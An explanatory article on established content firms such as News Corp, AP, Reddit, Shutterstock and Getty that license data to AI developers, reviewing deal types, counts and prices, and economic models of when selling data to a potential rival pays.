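# Established firms that supply training data to the AI systems that may displace them

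## What do established firms supply to AI developers?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and video, and AI developers, the companies that train or sell these systems, build them from existing works of the same kinds. Much of that material belongs to businesses such as newspapers, film studios, record labels, photo libraries and academic publishers, which were selling it long before chatbots existed. Since 2023, many of these firms have licensed their archives to AI developers, given them a live feed of new work or helped them build a product, usually for money. The resulting products often serve the suppliers' own customers.

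In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *The Times* of London, agreed to let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, display its journalism in answers to users' questions. The agreement, described in OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), also gives OpenAI current and archived articles, permission to use the content to enhance its products, and some journalistic advice. The reported price was more than $250 million over five years. Yet someone who gets the gist of a *Journal* story inside ChatGPT has less reason to pay for the *Journal*. News Corp evidently sees this danger, since its Dow Jones division sued Perplexity, an AI search company, the same year over what it called a "massive amount of illegal copying" of its articles. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) recounts both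 the agreement and the lawsuit.

Some established firms sell content to AI developers whose products may take their customers away, a loss known as displacement. Their reasons depend partly on what they sell, because "content" covers several quite different things.

### How a model uses the material

A language model is built from a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, software gives the model a passage, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. After enough text, the parameters hold grammar, style, many facts and occasionally whole passages that the model can reproduce word for word. The trained model can then run without the original files.

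Meta used 15 trillion tokens to train its Llama 3 model. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, estimates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much. He argues that any single book or post adds almost nothing, though a large and distinctive collection can still be worth paying for.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that developers use to make a general model reliable at a particular job. Individual sources matter more here than in the initial training. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that fine-tuning tends to use specific factual content, for example to get consistent and correct legal or medical answers. A medical publisher therefore has more to offer at this stage than its tiny share of the world's text would suggest. After fine-tuning, however, the developer can run the model without the publisher's books.

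In retrieval, also called grounding, the system searches the web or a database for documents relevant to a user's question and copies them into the model's input along with the question. The model writes its answer from those documents, and its parameters don't change. In Sag's example, a user asks Anthropic's Claude why a court let Google keep its Chrome browser, and Claude fetches about a dozen news reports and merges them into one summary.

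Only retrieval needs a continuing supply, because a chatbot cannot report last night's election result without a live source. A publisher that ends a training contract cannot remove its articles from the model's parameters, and the developer can keep selling the model unless the contract prevents it. Training isn't quite a one-off sale, since developers keep making new models and may want newer text for each, but a model can still work if its developer skips a year of a publisher's articles.

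### Four kinds of supply

A training licence permits a developer to use content to set a model's parameters. The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, sold one to OpenAI in July 2023 for part of its text archive. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that HarperCollins has licensed books at $5,000 a title, split evenly between publisher and author. A model trained on thousands of how-to books can answer questions that people would otherwise have bought one of those books to answer. But no single publisher's titles give the model that ability, and it would probably have competed with HarperCollins even without its books.

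A retrieval licence creates more direct competition because it lets the developer use the supplier's current content to answer users' questions. AP's later deal with Google puts the agency's real-time news into the Gemini chatbot (Wolff, Sholder and Safran, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026), whose answer can replace a visit to a news site for the same story that day. Yelp, the American site for reviews of local businesses, has gone further than most. In July 2026, MediaPost reported that Yelp had licensed content to OpenAI (*OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Seems To Be Building Ad Network*, 2026). By August, users could book a table or join a waiting list through Yelp without leaving ChatGPT (PYMNTS, *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT*, 2026), so Yelp keeps the booking but the customer no longer has to open Yelp.

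An output licence lets users generate material that shows protected characters, voices or styles. Disney's agreement with OpenAI covered more than 200 characters until OpenAI closed its video tool Sora in March 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Spotify and Universal Music have agreed licences for a tool that lets fans make covers and remixes of songs. The law firm Bird & Bird cites this as a sign of how many products the music industry is trying out. A fan's remix competes for listening time with the original recording, but a label that has licensed the tool can at least charge for it.

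In co-development, the supplier and the AI developer build a model or tool together, often using the supplier's archive. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing for Creative Works* lists "development" deals that the photo library Getty Images has with the chipmaker Nvidia and the video company Runway. An image generator built this way serves designers and advertisers who would otherwise license a photograph, so the supplier is helping to make a substitute for its own catalogue. In music, co-development has grown out of lawsuits. Warner Music settled with the song-generating start-ups Suno and Udio and signed licensing deals with both. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes joint subscription services that train their models only on licensed music.

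Contracts often mix these kinds. The *New York Times* lets Amazon train on its stories and read out excerpts of them through Alexa speakers. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI clearly includes retrieval. Its permission to "enhance" products looks broad enough to cover training too, but Sag reads the agreement as mainly a fee for access to paywalled articles and a licence to deliver summaries of them.

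### What the money buys besides copyright

The discussion site Reddit shows most clearly that copyright is only part of what established firms supply to AI developers. Its users keep the copyright in their posts and grant Reddit a broad but non-exclusive licence to use and sublicense them. Sag explains that under US law, the holder of a non-exclusive licence cannot sue for infringement. Reddit therefore could not have sued Google for copying the posts, yet Google pays it about $60 million a year.

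Reddit controls bulk access to its posts through its programming interface (API) and its terms of service. A developer could scrape the public pages instead, but scrapers break whenever a site changes its layout, and scraping against the terms risks a claim for breach of contract. Access matters even more when a supplier has a paywall, since some readings of fair use (the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission) protect a developer only if it had lawful access to the work. A site that has always published openly therefore has less access to sell. The licensing practitioner who writes as posth observes that the present arrangement rewards rights holders who lock up their material, and that communities that chose open licences have started to regret it.

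Buyers also pay for files they can trust. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a problem peculiar to data, which is that buyers cannot judge its quality without looking at it, and looking at it makes copying possible. Inspection also does not reveal who holds the rights. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information. An established publisher with an orderly, labelled archive and a contracts department can sell developers data with less uncertainty about its quality and rights.

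Fresh data matters mostly for retrieval. Anthropic paid a news publisher for the first time in November 2026, when it signed with AP. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, the company had relied on fair use for training for years, but on election night it needed results as states reported them, which fair use does not provide.

Established firms also supply protection from lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI and settled the case with a commercial deal (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, June 2026). This protection is more valuable when AI systems retrieve articles, because their answers tend to quote or closely paraphrase those articles, which is legally riskier than training on them. CREATe (2025), a British copyright research centre, attributes the worldwide spread of licensing to legal uncertainty and the need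 for good data.

People disagree about how much of this is really licensing. posth, who has worked in the trade for more than twenty years, calls most of the reported agreements "access deals", "commercial partnerships" or arrangements to avoid future disputes, arguing that a proper licence needs the consent of the original creators. posth admits that this is a bold statement, and it fits poorly with deals like HarperCollins's, which pays authors by the book. But Reema Selhi made a similar point in evidence to the UK Parliament, saying that many rights holders gain nothing from the agreements because AI companies do not think they need to clear copyright. Developers also have a tactical reason to be cautious about licensing, since it is hard to argue in court that training needs no permission while buying permission on a large scale.

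### How many deals, and for how much

Most data deals never become public. Jia and colleagues collected 73 that did and found no disclosed price for 57 of them. Of the 73 deals, 26 were for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic publishing and 14 for content that platform users had written or uploaded. OpenAI was the buyer in 24.

The sixteen known prices add up to $677.3 million. This total combines News Corp's $250 million for five years with Google's $60 million for one year of Reddit data. It counts only the lower figure for four deals that reportedly brought Shutterstock, a stock-image firm, between $25 million and $50 million each. News Corp alone accounts for 37% of the total, and Tempus, a health-data firm, for another 11%. The total is therefore neither a year's revenue nor the size of the market. The list is also loose, because it includes four lawsuits and two agreements from 2016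 and 2017 that gave hospital data to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Without the lawsuits, 53 of the remaining 69 entries still have no public price, so including them does not explain why most prices are missing.

Only six of the 73 deals mention any revenue share with the people who made the material. Only one of those six has a public figure, $2,500 a book, which matches the author's half of HarperCollins's $5,000. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas separately counted 78 training-data deals between 2020 and 2025. Of 24 major ones they examined, 7 paid the original creators. *Le Monde*'s journalists get 25% of the newspaper's income from AI deals, thanks to their union.

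Published counts of AI content licensing deals in 2026 ranged from about 90 to nearly 300. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who keeps a public spreadsheet, counted 91 in his June update, *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026), and 99 by September. The research firm Outsell counted more than 90 in June, according to Logue's *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026). Music Week's *BPI report* (2026) gives 274 agreements across the creative sectors. Jurcys and Fenwick give about 280 as of April 2026, but the CREATe page they cite dates from February 2025. The trade site AI Musicpreneur (2026) rounds the number up to 300.

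Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The 274 covers all kinds of commercial AI agreements, while Kelly records only those that companies have announced or reporters have uncovered. The unit counted also varies. On the Copyright Alliance's list, one start-up, ProRata, accounts for more than 500 publications, and a single Dow Jones service, Factiva, accounts for about 4,000 publishers. The list also includes talks that had not yet produced a contract. Nobody can count the confidential deals. A former content negotiator at Meta guessed, in speaking to Kelly, that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would imply about 4,500 to 9,100 private deals for Kelly's 91 public ones.

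Some of those counting the deals also have a stake in the total. The BPI, the British record labels' trade body, commissioned the research behind the count of 274, and in *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026) it urges the government to keep copyright law as it is. A high count helps the BPI argue that a licensing market works. Sag, who thinks licensing can never supply a leading language model, interprets much the same deals as a few big owners selling what amounts to a useful extra.

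The trackers agree more closely on the direction of change, which is toward live access and attribution. Kelly counted 2 deals with either term in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and in June he projected 34 for 2026. His totals for all public deals were 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, with 36 projected for 2026. If his projections hold, the share of deals with live access or attribution will have risen from one in six in 2023 to nearly all in 2026. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly estimates that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals, whereas the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included it. Book and journal publishers in the UK have moved the same way, from text mining to training deals by 2023 and then to retrieval. STM's summary, *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account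 of AI content licensing*, describes retrieval as a "meaningful and growing segment".

Live access gives suppliers something to sell again next year, but it also supplies the kind of product that most directly replaces visits to their own sites.

Financial data firms have taken live access furthest. S&P Global, Moody's and the London Stock Exchange Group have connected their databases to Claude through what Outsell's *AI Licensing* describes as metered channels. The data stays on the supplier's machines, an AI agent retrieves a figure when it needs one, and the supplier charges for use. The model therefore doesn't need to memorise every credit rating. The news industry is beginning to try something similar. In November 2026, Yahoo signed up to a collective scheme that allocates money according to how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the source (Deck,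 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*), so an article used only to check a fact might earn less.

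## When does selling data to a future rival pay?

Patent owners faced this choice long before publishers did. A chemical company that invents a better way to make a plastic can keep the process to itself or license it to another producer, which will then sell the same plastic to the same customers. Licensing pays if the fee is larger than the profit the company loses to the stronger competition. Arora and Fosfuri (2003), in *Licensing the market for technology*, call the fee the revenue effect and the loss the rent dissipation effect, a "rent" being the extra profit a firm makes because it has few competitors.

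A firm with no competitors loses more by licensing its technology to a rival than it can earn in fees, as economists used to expect of firms in general. Suppose the price of a product is 1 minus the total quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. A monopolist does best by selling 0.5 at a price of 0.5, which earns 0.25. If it licenses one newcomer and the two choose their quantities independently, each earns 0.111. Even if the monopolist took the newcomer's entire profit as its fee, it would earn only 0.222, so it keeps the technology to itself.

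Licensing can pay, however, when two incumbents have competing technologies. Each earns 0.111 at first. If one of them licenses a newcomer, three firms share the market and earn 0.0625 each. The licensor collects the newcomer's profit as well as its own, for a total of 0.125. It gains because the other incumbent bears much of the damage, falling from 0.111 to 0.0625. In the working paper of the same title, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) write the gain as 2π(N + 1) − π(N), where π(N) is the profit of each firm when N firms compete.

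The injured incumbent has the same incentive. If each licenses one newcomer, each ends up with 0.08, less than it had at the start. But neither wants to stop alone, because it would then have only 0.0625. Content suppliers that sign with AI developers one by one may be in a similar trap.

Fosfuri (2006), in *The Licensing Dilemma*, tested the theory on large chemical companies and 107 of their products between 1986 and 1996. Firms licensed more as the number of companies with a usable technology grew, up to a point, and then licensed less. The market for ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, shows how pressure to license builds. Union Carbide, the largest producer, used its process only in its own plants. Scientific Design, an engineering firm with no ethylene glycol sales to protect, licensed its rival process to anyone who would pay. Shell licensed too, and Union Carbide eventually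 began to license selectively.

Fosfuri also found less licensing by firms with large market shares and by firms whose technology produced a distinctive product. A similar pattern would make sense in news. An AI product that licenses a routine report on a company's quarterly earnings draws readers from every site that ran the same numbers, so the licensor bears only a small part of the loss. An AI product that licenses a specialist newsletter's analysis draws readers mostly from that newsletter. But the newsletter can probably also charge more, so Fosfuri's findings on chemical firms aren't enough to determine whether a publisher should license.

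A newcomer needs a patent licence from somebody to make the plastic, but a chatbot will answer questions about the news even without any particular newspaper's articles. A newspaper should therefore weigh its fee against only the losses that its own articles cause. Fosfuri makes this point about technology licensing. If a rival can get an equivalent technology from another owner, a firm that refuses to license still faces the competition but collects nothing.

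Licensing can also change what the rival does next. Gallini argued in *Deterrence by market sharing* (1984) that an incumbent may license a newcomer so that the newcomer gives up its own research. As Hasson summarises in *Horizontal Licensing* (2004), the incumbent keeps its market share and avoids the risk that the research produces something better than its own technology. Hasson also describes the economist Carl Shapiro's 1985 point that a royalty on each unit raises the licensee's costs and so makes it compete less aggressively. A flat annual fee doesn't raise the cost of producing each AI answer, but a charge per use, like those financial data firms now levy on AI agents, raises it slightly.

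An AI developer's closest equivalent to "its own research" is paying people to write new material. Mercor, which finds specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories, has annual recurring revenue of $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. If a supplier refuses to sell, the developer may go to Mercor instead.

### Selling to a developer that can buy elsewhere

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models this situation as a game between one supplier and one AI developer that compete for the same users. The supplier moves first and chooses α, the share of its data to hand over, from 0 to 1. After seeing α, the developer chooses x, the amount of data to buy from outside experts at a cost of c per unit. The developer can hold at most one full dataset, so x can be at most 1 − α. The developer also pays the supplier a price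 of m for each unit of the supplier's data. If m is negative, the supplier pays the developer to take the data.

Each user wants a single piece of information. The chance that the developer got it from the supplier is α, and the chance that the developer got it from experts is x. The user stays with the supplier only if the developer has it from neither source, so the supplier's share of users, or traffic, is

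T = (1 − α)(1 − x).

Let R be what the supplier would earn if it kept every user, and r what the developer would earn if it won them all. The payoffs are then

- supplier: R × T + m × α
- developer: r × (1 − T) − c × x − m × α.

The way to solve such a game is to start with the last move. Suppose the supplier has already handed over a share α. Another unit of expert data costs the developer c, and it wins only users whom the supplier's data has not already won, who are a fraction 1 − α of the total. It is therefore worth r(1 − α). This value doesn't depend on how much expert data the developer has bought so far, so the developer buys either as much as it can or nothing. It stops buying once r(1 − α) has fallen to c, which happens when

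α = 1 − c/r.

The supplier can thus stop the developer from buying outside data by sharing enough of its own. Taitler and colleagues give an example with R = r = 1, an expert cost of 0.32 and a price of −0.1, so the supplier pays the developer. If the supplier shares nothing, the developer spends 0.32 on a full set of expert data and takes every user. The developer makes 0.68 and the supplier makes 0.

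If the supplier instead shares 68% of its data, the developer buys nothing from experts. Ordering the missing 32% would cost 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.1024. But 68% of what the experts wrote would repeat material the developer already had, so the order would win only 0.1024 of the users, exactly what it cost. (Taitler and colleagues assume that a developer with nothing to gain either way doesn't buy.) The supplier keeps 32% of the users and pays 0.068, which leaves it with 0.252. If it shared less and let the developer fill the gap with expert data, it would end up with at most about 0.20.

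The supplier therefore pays to hand over two thirds of its archive and is still better off than if it had refused. Other prices give the following results.

| Price per unit (m) | Share handed over | Supplier's payoff | Developer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| −0.1 (supplier pays) | 68% | 0.252 | 0.748 |
| 0 | 68% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| +0.1 (developer pays) | 68% | 0.388 | 0.612 |

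The share stays the same in all three deals because the supplier sets it to stop the developer from buying from experts, and the price doesn't affect that threshold. The supplier hands over 36% or less, and lets the developer buy the rest from experts, only if the price falls to −0.28 or lower.

The last row shows the ordinary case, in which the developer pays the supplier. The developer gets 0.612, less than the 0.68 it would get with no deal. The two sides have little to share because they earn the same amount per user, so moving a user from one to the other creates no value. The only saving is the 0.32 that the developer no longer spends on experts. At a price of zero, the supplier already gets all of that saving through the users it keeps, so any higher price leaves the developer worse off than with no deal.

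Taitler and colleagues prove that in this version of the game no positive price leaves both sides better off than no sharing. Yet in the disclosed deals, developers pay the suppliers. If the model is roughly right about the data, developers must be paying for something else, such as legal safety or fresher material. At a price of 0.1, this would have to be worth at least 0.068 to the developer, which is the whole fee.

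This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the developer must accept whatever the supplier offers. Taitler and colleagues compare this to an output contract, in which a buyer agrees in advance to take everything a seller produces. The assumption fits two companies that have already signed a framework deal with a fixed price, but not a first negotiation, where a developer facing the last row of the table would refuse and hire the experts. A supplier therefore can't count on a payoff of 0.388 just by naming a price.

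The overlap between expert data and the supplier's data matters nearly as much. In the main version, experts write without regard to what the developer has already received, so they repeat much of it. In an appendix, Taitler and colleagues let the overlap vary. Traffic becomes 1 − α − x + γαx, where γ measures the waste from duplication and γ = 1 gives the original game. The developer now stops buying at α = (r − c)/(γr). With γ at 0.9 and a price of 0.05, the supplier sells about 76% of its data and ends up with 0.282, while the developer makes 0.718. Both gain, even though the developer pays for the data. It would pay at most r(1 − γ), or 0.1 per unit.

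The extreme case is γ = 0, where experts can fill exactly the gaps that the supplier leaves. Sharing then doesn't protect the supplier, because the developer buys any missing data from experts at 0.32 a unit and takes every user whatever the supplier does. But the developer will pay the supplier up to 0.32 a unit, because experts would charge that much for the same material. This is close to Fosfuri's case of the rival that enters anyway, and the supplier should sell.

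The example doesn't need the cap on the developer's total data, which looks odd for companies that train on trillions of tokens. Without the cap, a developer that had received 68% of the archive would still find each extra unit of expert data worth exactly what it cost. Taitler and colleagues also suggest another reading of the cap, on which a developer with more than one full dataset is so good that it wins every user. The example fails on that reading, because after receiving 68%, the developer could buy slightly more than 0.32 of a dataset from experts for about 0.10 and take the remaining users, who are worth 0.32.

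The game also has a single supplier, whose archive covers everything users want to know. A trade publisher with a few hundred books can't satisfy a developer's demand for expert data by sharing 68% of them. The protective motive is most plausible where one company holds most of the useful material in a narrow field, but even there nobody has shown that a supplier signed a deal for this reason.

### When paying creators increases displacement

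Many photographers and illustrators sell through a marketplace that sets the price of their pictures. If the marketplace also trains an image generator on those pictures, it competes with the people whose work it sells. Customers of Shutterstock and Adobe Stock can already use such a generator instead of buying a picture.

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a marketplace with two creators, one better than the other. Customers' tastes lie along a line, with one creator's style at each end. A customer's benefit from buying a creator's picture is its quality, minus its price, minus the distance between her taste and the creator's style. Her benefit from using the AI is its quality minus its price. Distance doesn't matter because she can prompt for exactly what she wants.

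The AI's quality is a base level plus half of each creator's quality. If the marketplace has trained it on only one creator, customers whose tastes are far from that creator must put more effort into prompting. Each creator bears a cost of staying on the site, and if her income doesn't cover that cost, she leaves and takes her data with her.

Luo and colleagues compare two sets of rules. Without payment for training, a creator must allow training if she wants to sell on the site, and she earns only a share of her own sales. With payment, she may opt out of training, and the creators who stay in also split a share of the AI's revenue equally. The table applies their formulas to the values from their illustrations: qualities of 0.4 and 0.7, a base level of 0 for the AI, a creators' share of 30%, and costs of staying set at half the highest level the model allows.

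| | Before the AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers of the AI | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
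| Stronger creator's income | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Marketplace's profit | 0.106 | 0.429 | 0.389 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.003 |

Payment raises the AI's share of customers from about 60% to 92.5% by changing the price of the human work. The AI is no better and no cheaper than before.

If the marketplace doesn't pay creators for training data, it has to keep the weaker creator in business through picture sales, her only income. If she left, the AI would get worse, and Luo and colleagues show that the marketplace would then make less than it did before it had an AI. It therefore holds the price of creators' pictures at 0.351, which is low enough that some customers still choose hers and her sales just cover her cost of staying.

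When the weaker creator is paid a share of the AI revenue, she would stay on the site even if nobody bought her pictures, because that share is about fifteen times what she earned from pictures under the other rules. The marketplace can therefore charge more for creators' pictures. It has reason to, because it keeps 70% of either kind of sale and an AI picture sells for 0.55. At a price of 0.625, a picture of quality 0.4 has no buyers. The weaker creator gains nothing by opting out, since she would lose her AI income and still have no customers.

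Both creators end up richer. Customers lose the most. Their consumer surplus (the value they get above what they pay) almost disappears, because the AI's price equals the full value of an AI picture to them and human pictures, once a bargain, are now expensive. The marketplace also loses in this example, so it would not pay unless the law required it. When the creators' costs of staying are at the top of the allowed range, however, its profit without payment drops to 0.353, and it would choose to pay. Total gains are higher with payment (0.544 against 0.519) because more customers get a picture that matches their taste.

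The difference grows as the AI improves. The marketplace raises the price of AI pictures whether or not creators are paid for data. If they aren't paid, it leaves the price of their pictures alone, so they keep their customers. If they are, it raises that price too, and once the AI's base level reaches 0.15 in this example, the AI serves the whole market and each creator earns 0.105 from data and nothing from pictures.

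The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which Luo and colleagues say fits licences that need renewing or sites that rely on a flow of new work. If the marketplace has permanent rights to old pictures, or a trained model it can keep using, it loses much less when an unpaid creator leaves. It then has less reason to protect her sales, and she could lose her customers and her income.

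Both creators in the model are also pivotal suppliers, meaning that the AI would be noticeably worse if either one refused to supply data. The marketplace holds its prices down only for that reason. On a site with many thousands of photographers, almost no individual photographer is pivotal, so unpaid photographers there probably have less protection than in the model. Payment would then also add less displacement than the model predicts.

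News is different again because News Corp, not OpenAI, sets the price of a *Wall Street Journal* subscription, and News Corp has no reason to price out its own readers after selling a licence. The mechanism applies to marketplaces that control both prices.

Luo and colleagues test some of their other assumptions. If the marketplace divides the AI revenue by each creator's contribution to quality, the weaker creator's income in the example falls from 0.076 to about 0.056, still far above her costs, and prices and sales don't change. But if her pictures improve the AI only slightly, her share may be too small to keep her on the site. Clumsy AI tools also limit the effect, because the weaker creator starts to sell again if prompting takes customers enough effort, even after the AI has trained on both creators. In the example, that effort has to be worth about 0.36, roughly two thirds of the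 AI picture's value.

In the model, creators get a fixed fraction of all AI revenue, so their income grows as the AI takes over. Few of the public deals mention any revenue share, and a creator paid a one-off fee would have no such protection against lost sales. Luo and colleagues also leave the making of new work out of the model, so it remains an open question whether a photographer who sells no pictures but still collects data income would keep taking them or live off her archive.

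Payment has the opposite effect in Chaimanowong's *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), which models a platform that sells no AI pictures of its own. Creators can make work by hand, at a cost, or generate it for free, but the AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. Audiences lose interest, and the platform's revenue falls. Paying extra for valuable work gets more creators to work by hand and raises the platform's profit, even though the platform can't tell which items came from an AI. The two results are compatible because Chaimanowong's platform pays for new work to show its audience, while the marketplace in Luo and colleagues' model pays for data that trains a competing product.

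### What the models leave out

Neither Taitler's game nor Luo's marketplace includes losses that come later from a deal made today, yet the timing of those losses can decide whether a supplier signs. For example, a hypothetical deal might pay a publisher 10 a year for five years and then cost it 8 a year in lost subscriptions forever. A publisher that can borrow at 5% should refuse, because the fees are worth about 43 today and the losses about 125. If it could borrow only at 30%, the fees would be worth about 24 and the losses about 7, so it should sign.

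Financial distress can make it rational for a firm to accept a deal that would be bad for a healthy one. A newspaper that expects to close within five years doesn't expect to bear the later losses from helping a rival. Distress also weakens its bargaining position, because a developer that knows the newspaper needs cash by spring can offer less.

An executive at a healthy company may think the same way if a bonus depends on this year's revenue. Fosfuri remarks that firms concentrate on the fee when they strike a licensing deal. But there is some evidence that licensors anticipate the damage licensing can do. *I never promised you a rose garden* found that companies that licensed out valuable technologies tended to see slower growth in their own market share, and that they asked for stronger payment terms in return. It is hard to say whether the licensing caused the slower growth, since a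 company already losing market share has more reason to license.

Some suppliers may want a stake in the developer. In Taitler's example, a supplier that shares nothing gets 0 while the developer makes 0.68. If the supplier owned a tenth of the developer, it would still have 0.068. The stake works as insurance because it pays most when the supplier's own business does worst. The stake alone doesn't justify selling data, since a supplier could buy shares and keep its archive. But a private developer can choose its shareholders, and it may sell a stake only to a supplier that licenses its data. With that stake, the supplier also has less reason to withhold data later, since it would bear a tenth of the harm to the developer.

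A supplier may also sign to learn how to use the technology. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, News Corp takes part of its payment from OpenAI as credits for OpenAI's models. A newsroom that experiments with the models may find cheaper ways to work or products of its own to sell. But any customer can buy the same access, so the credits are worth at most their price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also point out that changing providers becomes more expensive as a supplier builds the models into its production systems. This could make it harder to turn down a renewal of the licence.

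The buyer also learns from what it buys. Fosfuri recounts how RCA, the American electronics company, licensed its colour television technology to several Japanese manufacturers for use in Japan only. They mastered it quickly and were soon competing with RCA in the United States.

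## Why do news publishers sign, and does it pay?

AP signed a training deal with OpenAI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch, and neither side disclosed the price. Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild*, *Politico* and *Business Insider*, signed one that December. Its agreement also let ChatGPT answer questions with summaries of Axel Springer articles, including some behind a paywall.

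OpenAI then signed the *Financial Times*, the magazine group Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), News Corp, Vox Media and *The Atlantic* in about a month in the spring of 2024. According to Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals*, OpenAI was offering some publishers $1 million to $5 million a year, a tenth or less of News Corp's reported fee.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft instead, and sold its first AI licence to Amazon in May 2025. Meta started buying on a large scale that December, when it signed seven publishers, including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, has now joined them. OpenAI has signed India's two largest newspaper groups, and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites estimates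 of what those deals could be worth.

| Date | Deal | Reported price per year | What the licence covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | AP and OpenAI | Not disclosed | Training |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer and OpenAI | Not disclosed | Training and retrieval |
| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | Up to $50 million, partly in credits | Retrieval, possibly training |
| May 2025 | *New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million | Training and retrieval |
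| March 2026 | News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million for three years | Use in Meta's AI products |
| 2026 | *Times of India* publisher and OpenAI | About $5 million | Not disclosed |
| 2026 | Indian Express Group and OpenAI | About $3 million | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Condé Nast and Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Meta's deals are hard to classify as training or retrieval deals. Davies describes the December 2025 agreements as putting publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, which suggests training, but Meta presented them as a way for its assistant to answer news questions with links to publishers' sites. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, calls his company's agreement a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under those terms, People Inc. earns the same however often Meta's assistant uses its recipes, so Meta has no financial reason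 to limit that use.

### The reasons executives gave

Joey Levin, then chief executive of Dotdash Meredith's owner IAC, told investors in May 2024 that publishers should get paid for the use of their content and that AI products should credit their sources. He said the OpenAI deal provided for both, stressed that it wasn't exclusive, and hoped it would be the first of several. *The Atlantic* expected to influence how ChatGPT presents news and to build products with OpenAI's tools, while Vox Media wanted help with its advertising data. Roger Lynch, who ran Condé Nast, told staff in August 2024 that the company's OpenAI deal would begin to make up for revenue that publishers had lost to technology companies, most recently through changes in search.

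Executives speaking anonymously were less sure. The Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) draws on interviews with 34 people, 24 of them from news organisations, held between May and October 2024. Opinions of the deals ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money". Most thought the early deals at least set a precedent that journalism is worth paying for. Several wanted to be close to the technology companies mainly to find out what was coming. One executive made it a rule to accept conversations with platforms and hear what they had to say. The interviewees weren't a representative sample, as the researchers point out, but executives have more reason to be frank in an anonymous interview than on an earnings call.

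In these accounts, publishers signed because they wanted money for content that AI developers were already taking, and because they worried about being left out. Nobody mentions the motive in Taitler's game, where a supplier hands over data so that the developer will buy less of it from experts.

### The case against signing, two years on

Jessica Lessin, who founded the technology news site The Information, made the best-known case against the deals in *The Atlantic* a week before the magazine announced its own deal. She argued that publishers were in effect "settling without litigation", giving up their credibility for "relative pennies" to companies whose products would replace them. She thought it was too early to sell. Francesco Marconi, a computational journalist, argued that a developer has little reason to renew a deal once it has trained on the archive. Newsroom unions objected to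 how managers had handled the deals. Vox Media's union complained that staff had no warning, and the union at *The Atlantic* asked what exactly the company had licensed.

Marconi's argument applies best to a pure training licence like AP's. Since then the market has moved towards live access, which a developer has to keep buying, and publishers have found new customers. People Inc. licensed its content to OpenAI and then to Meta, as Levin had hoped, and AP has added Google and Anthropic. But some of the large early contracts have years left. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI lasts until 2029, and it won't be clear until then what OpenAI thinks a renewal is worth.

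Prices don't show much reward for waiting. News Corp signed early and still got up to $50 million a year from Meta, about as much as it gets from OpenAI. The *Times* held out for another year and got less than half of that from Amazon, though this may be a good price for what is mostly one newspaper. The Indian deals fall within the range that OpenAI was offering in 2024. With so few known prices, and such different publishers, I wouldn't

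 read more into the comparison than that.

The unions' complaint about secrecy still holds. Meta's partners have disclosed little about their terms, and Condé Nast's deal became public only because Lynch mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people and two of them talked to a reporter.

### Small next to revenue, larger next to profit

News Corp's two known deals are worth up to $100 million a year, a little over 1% of the $8.45 billion in revenue the company reported for the year to June 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon pays the *Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, just under 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion.

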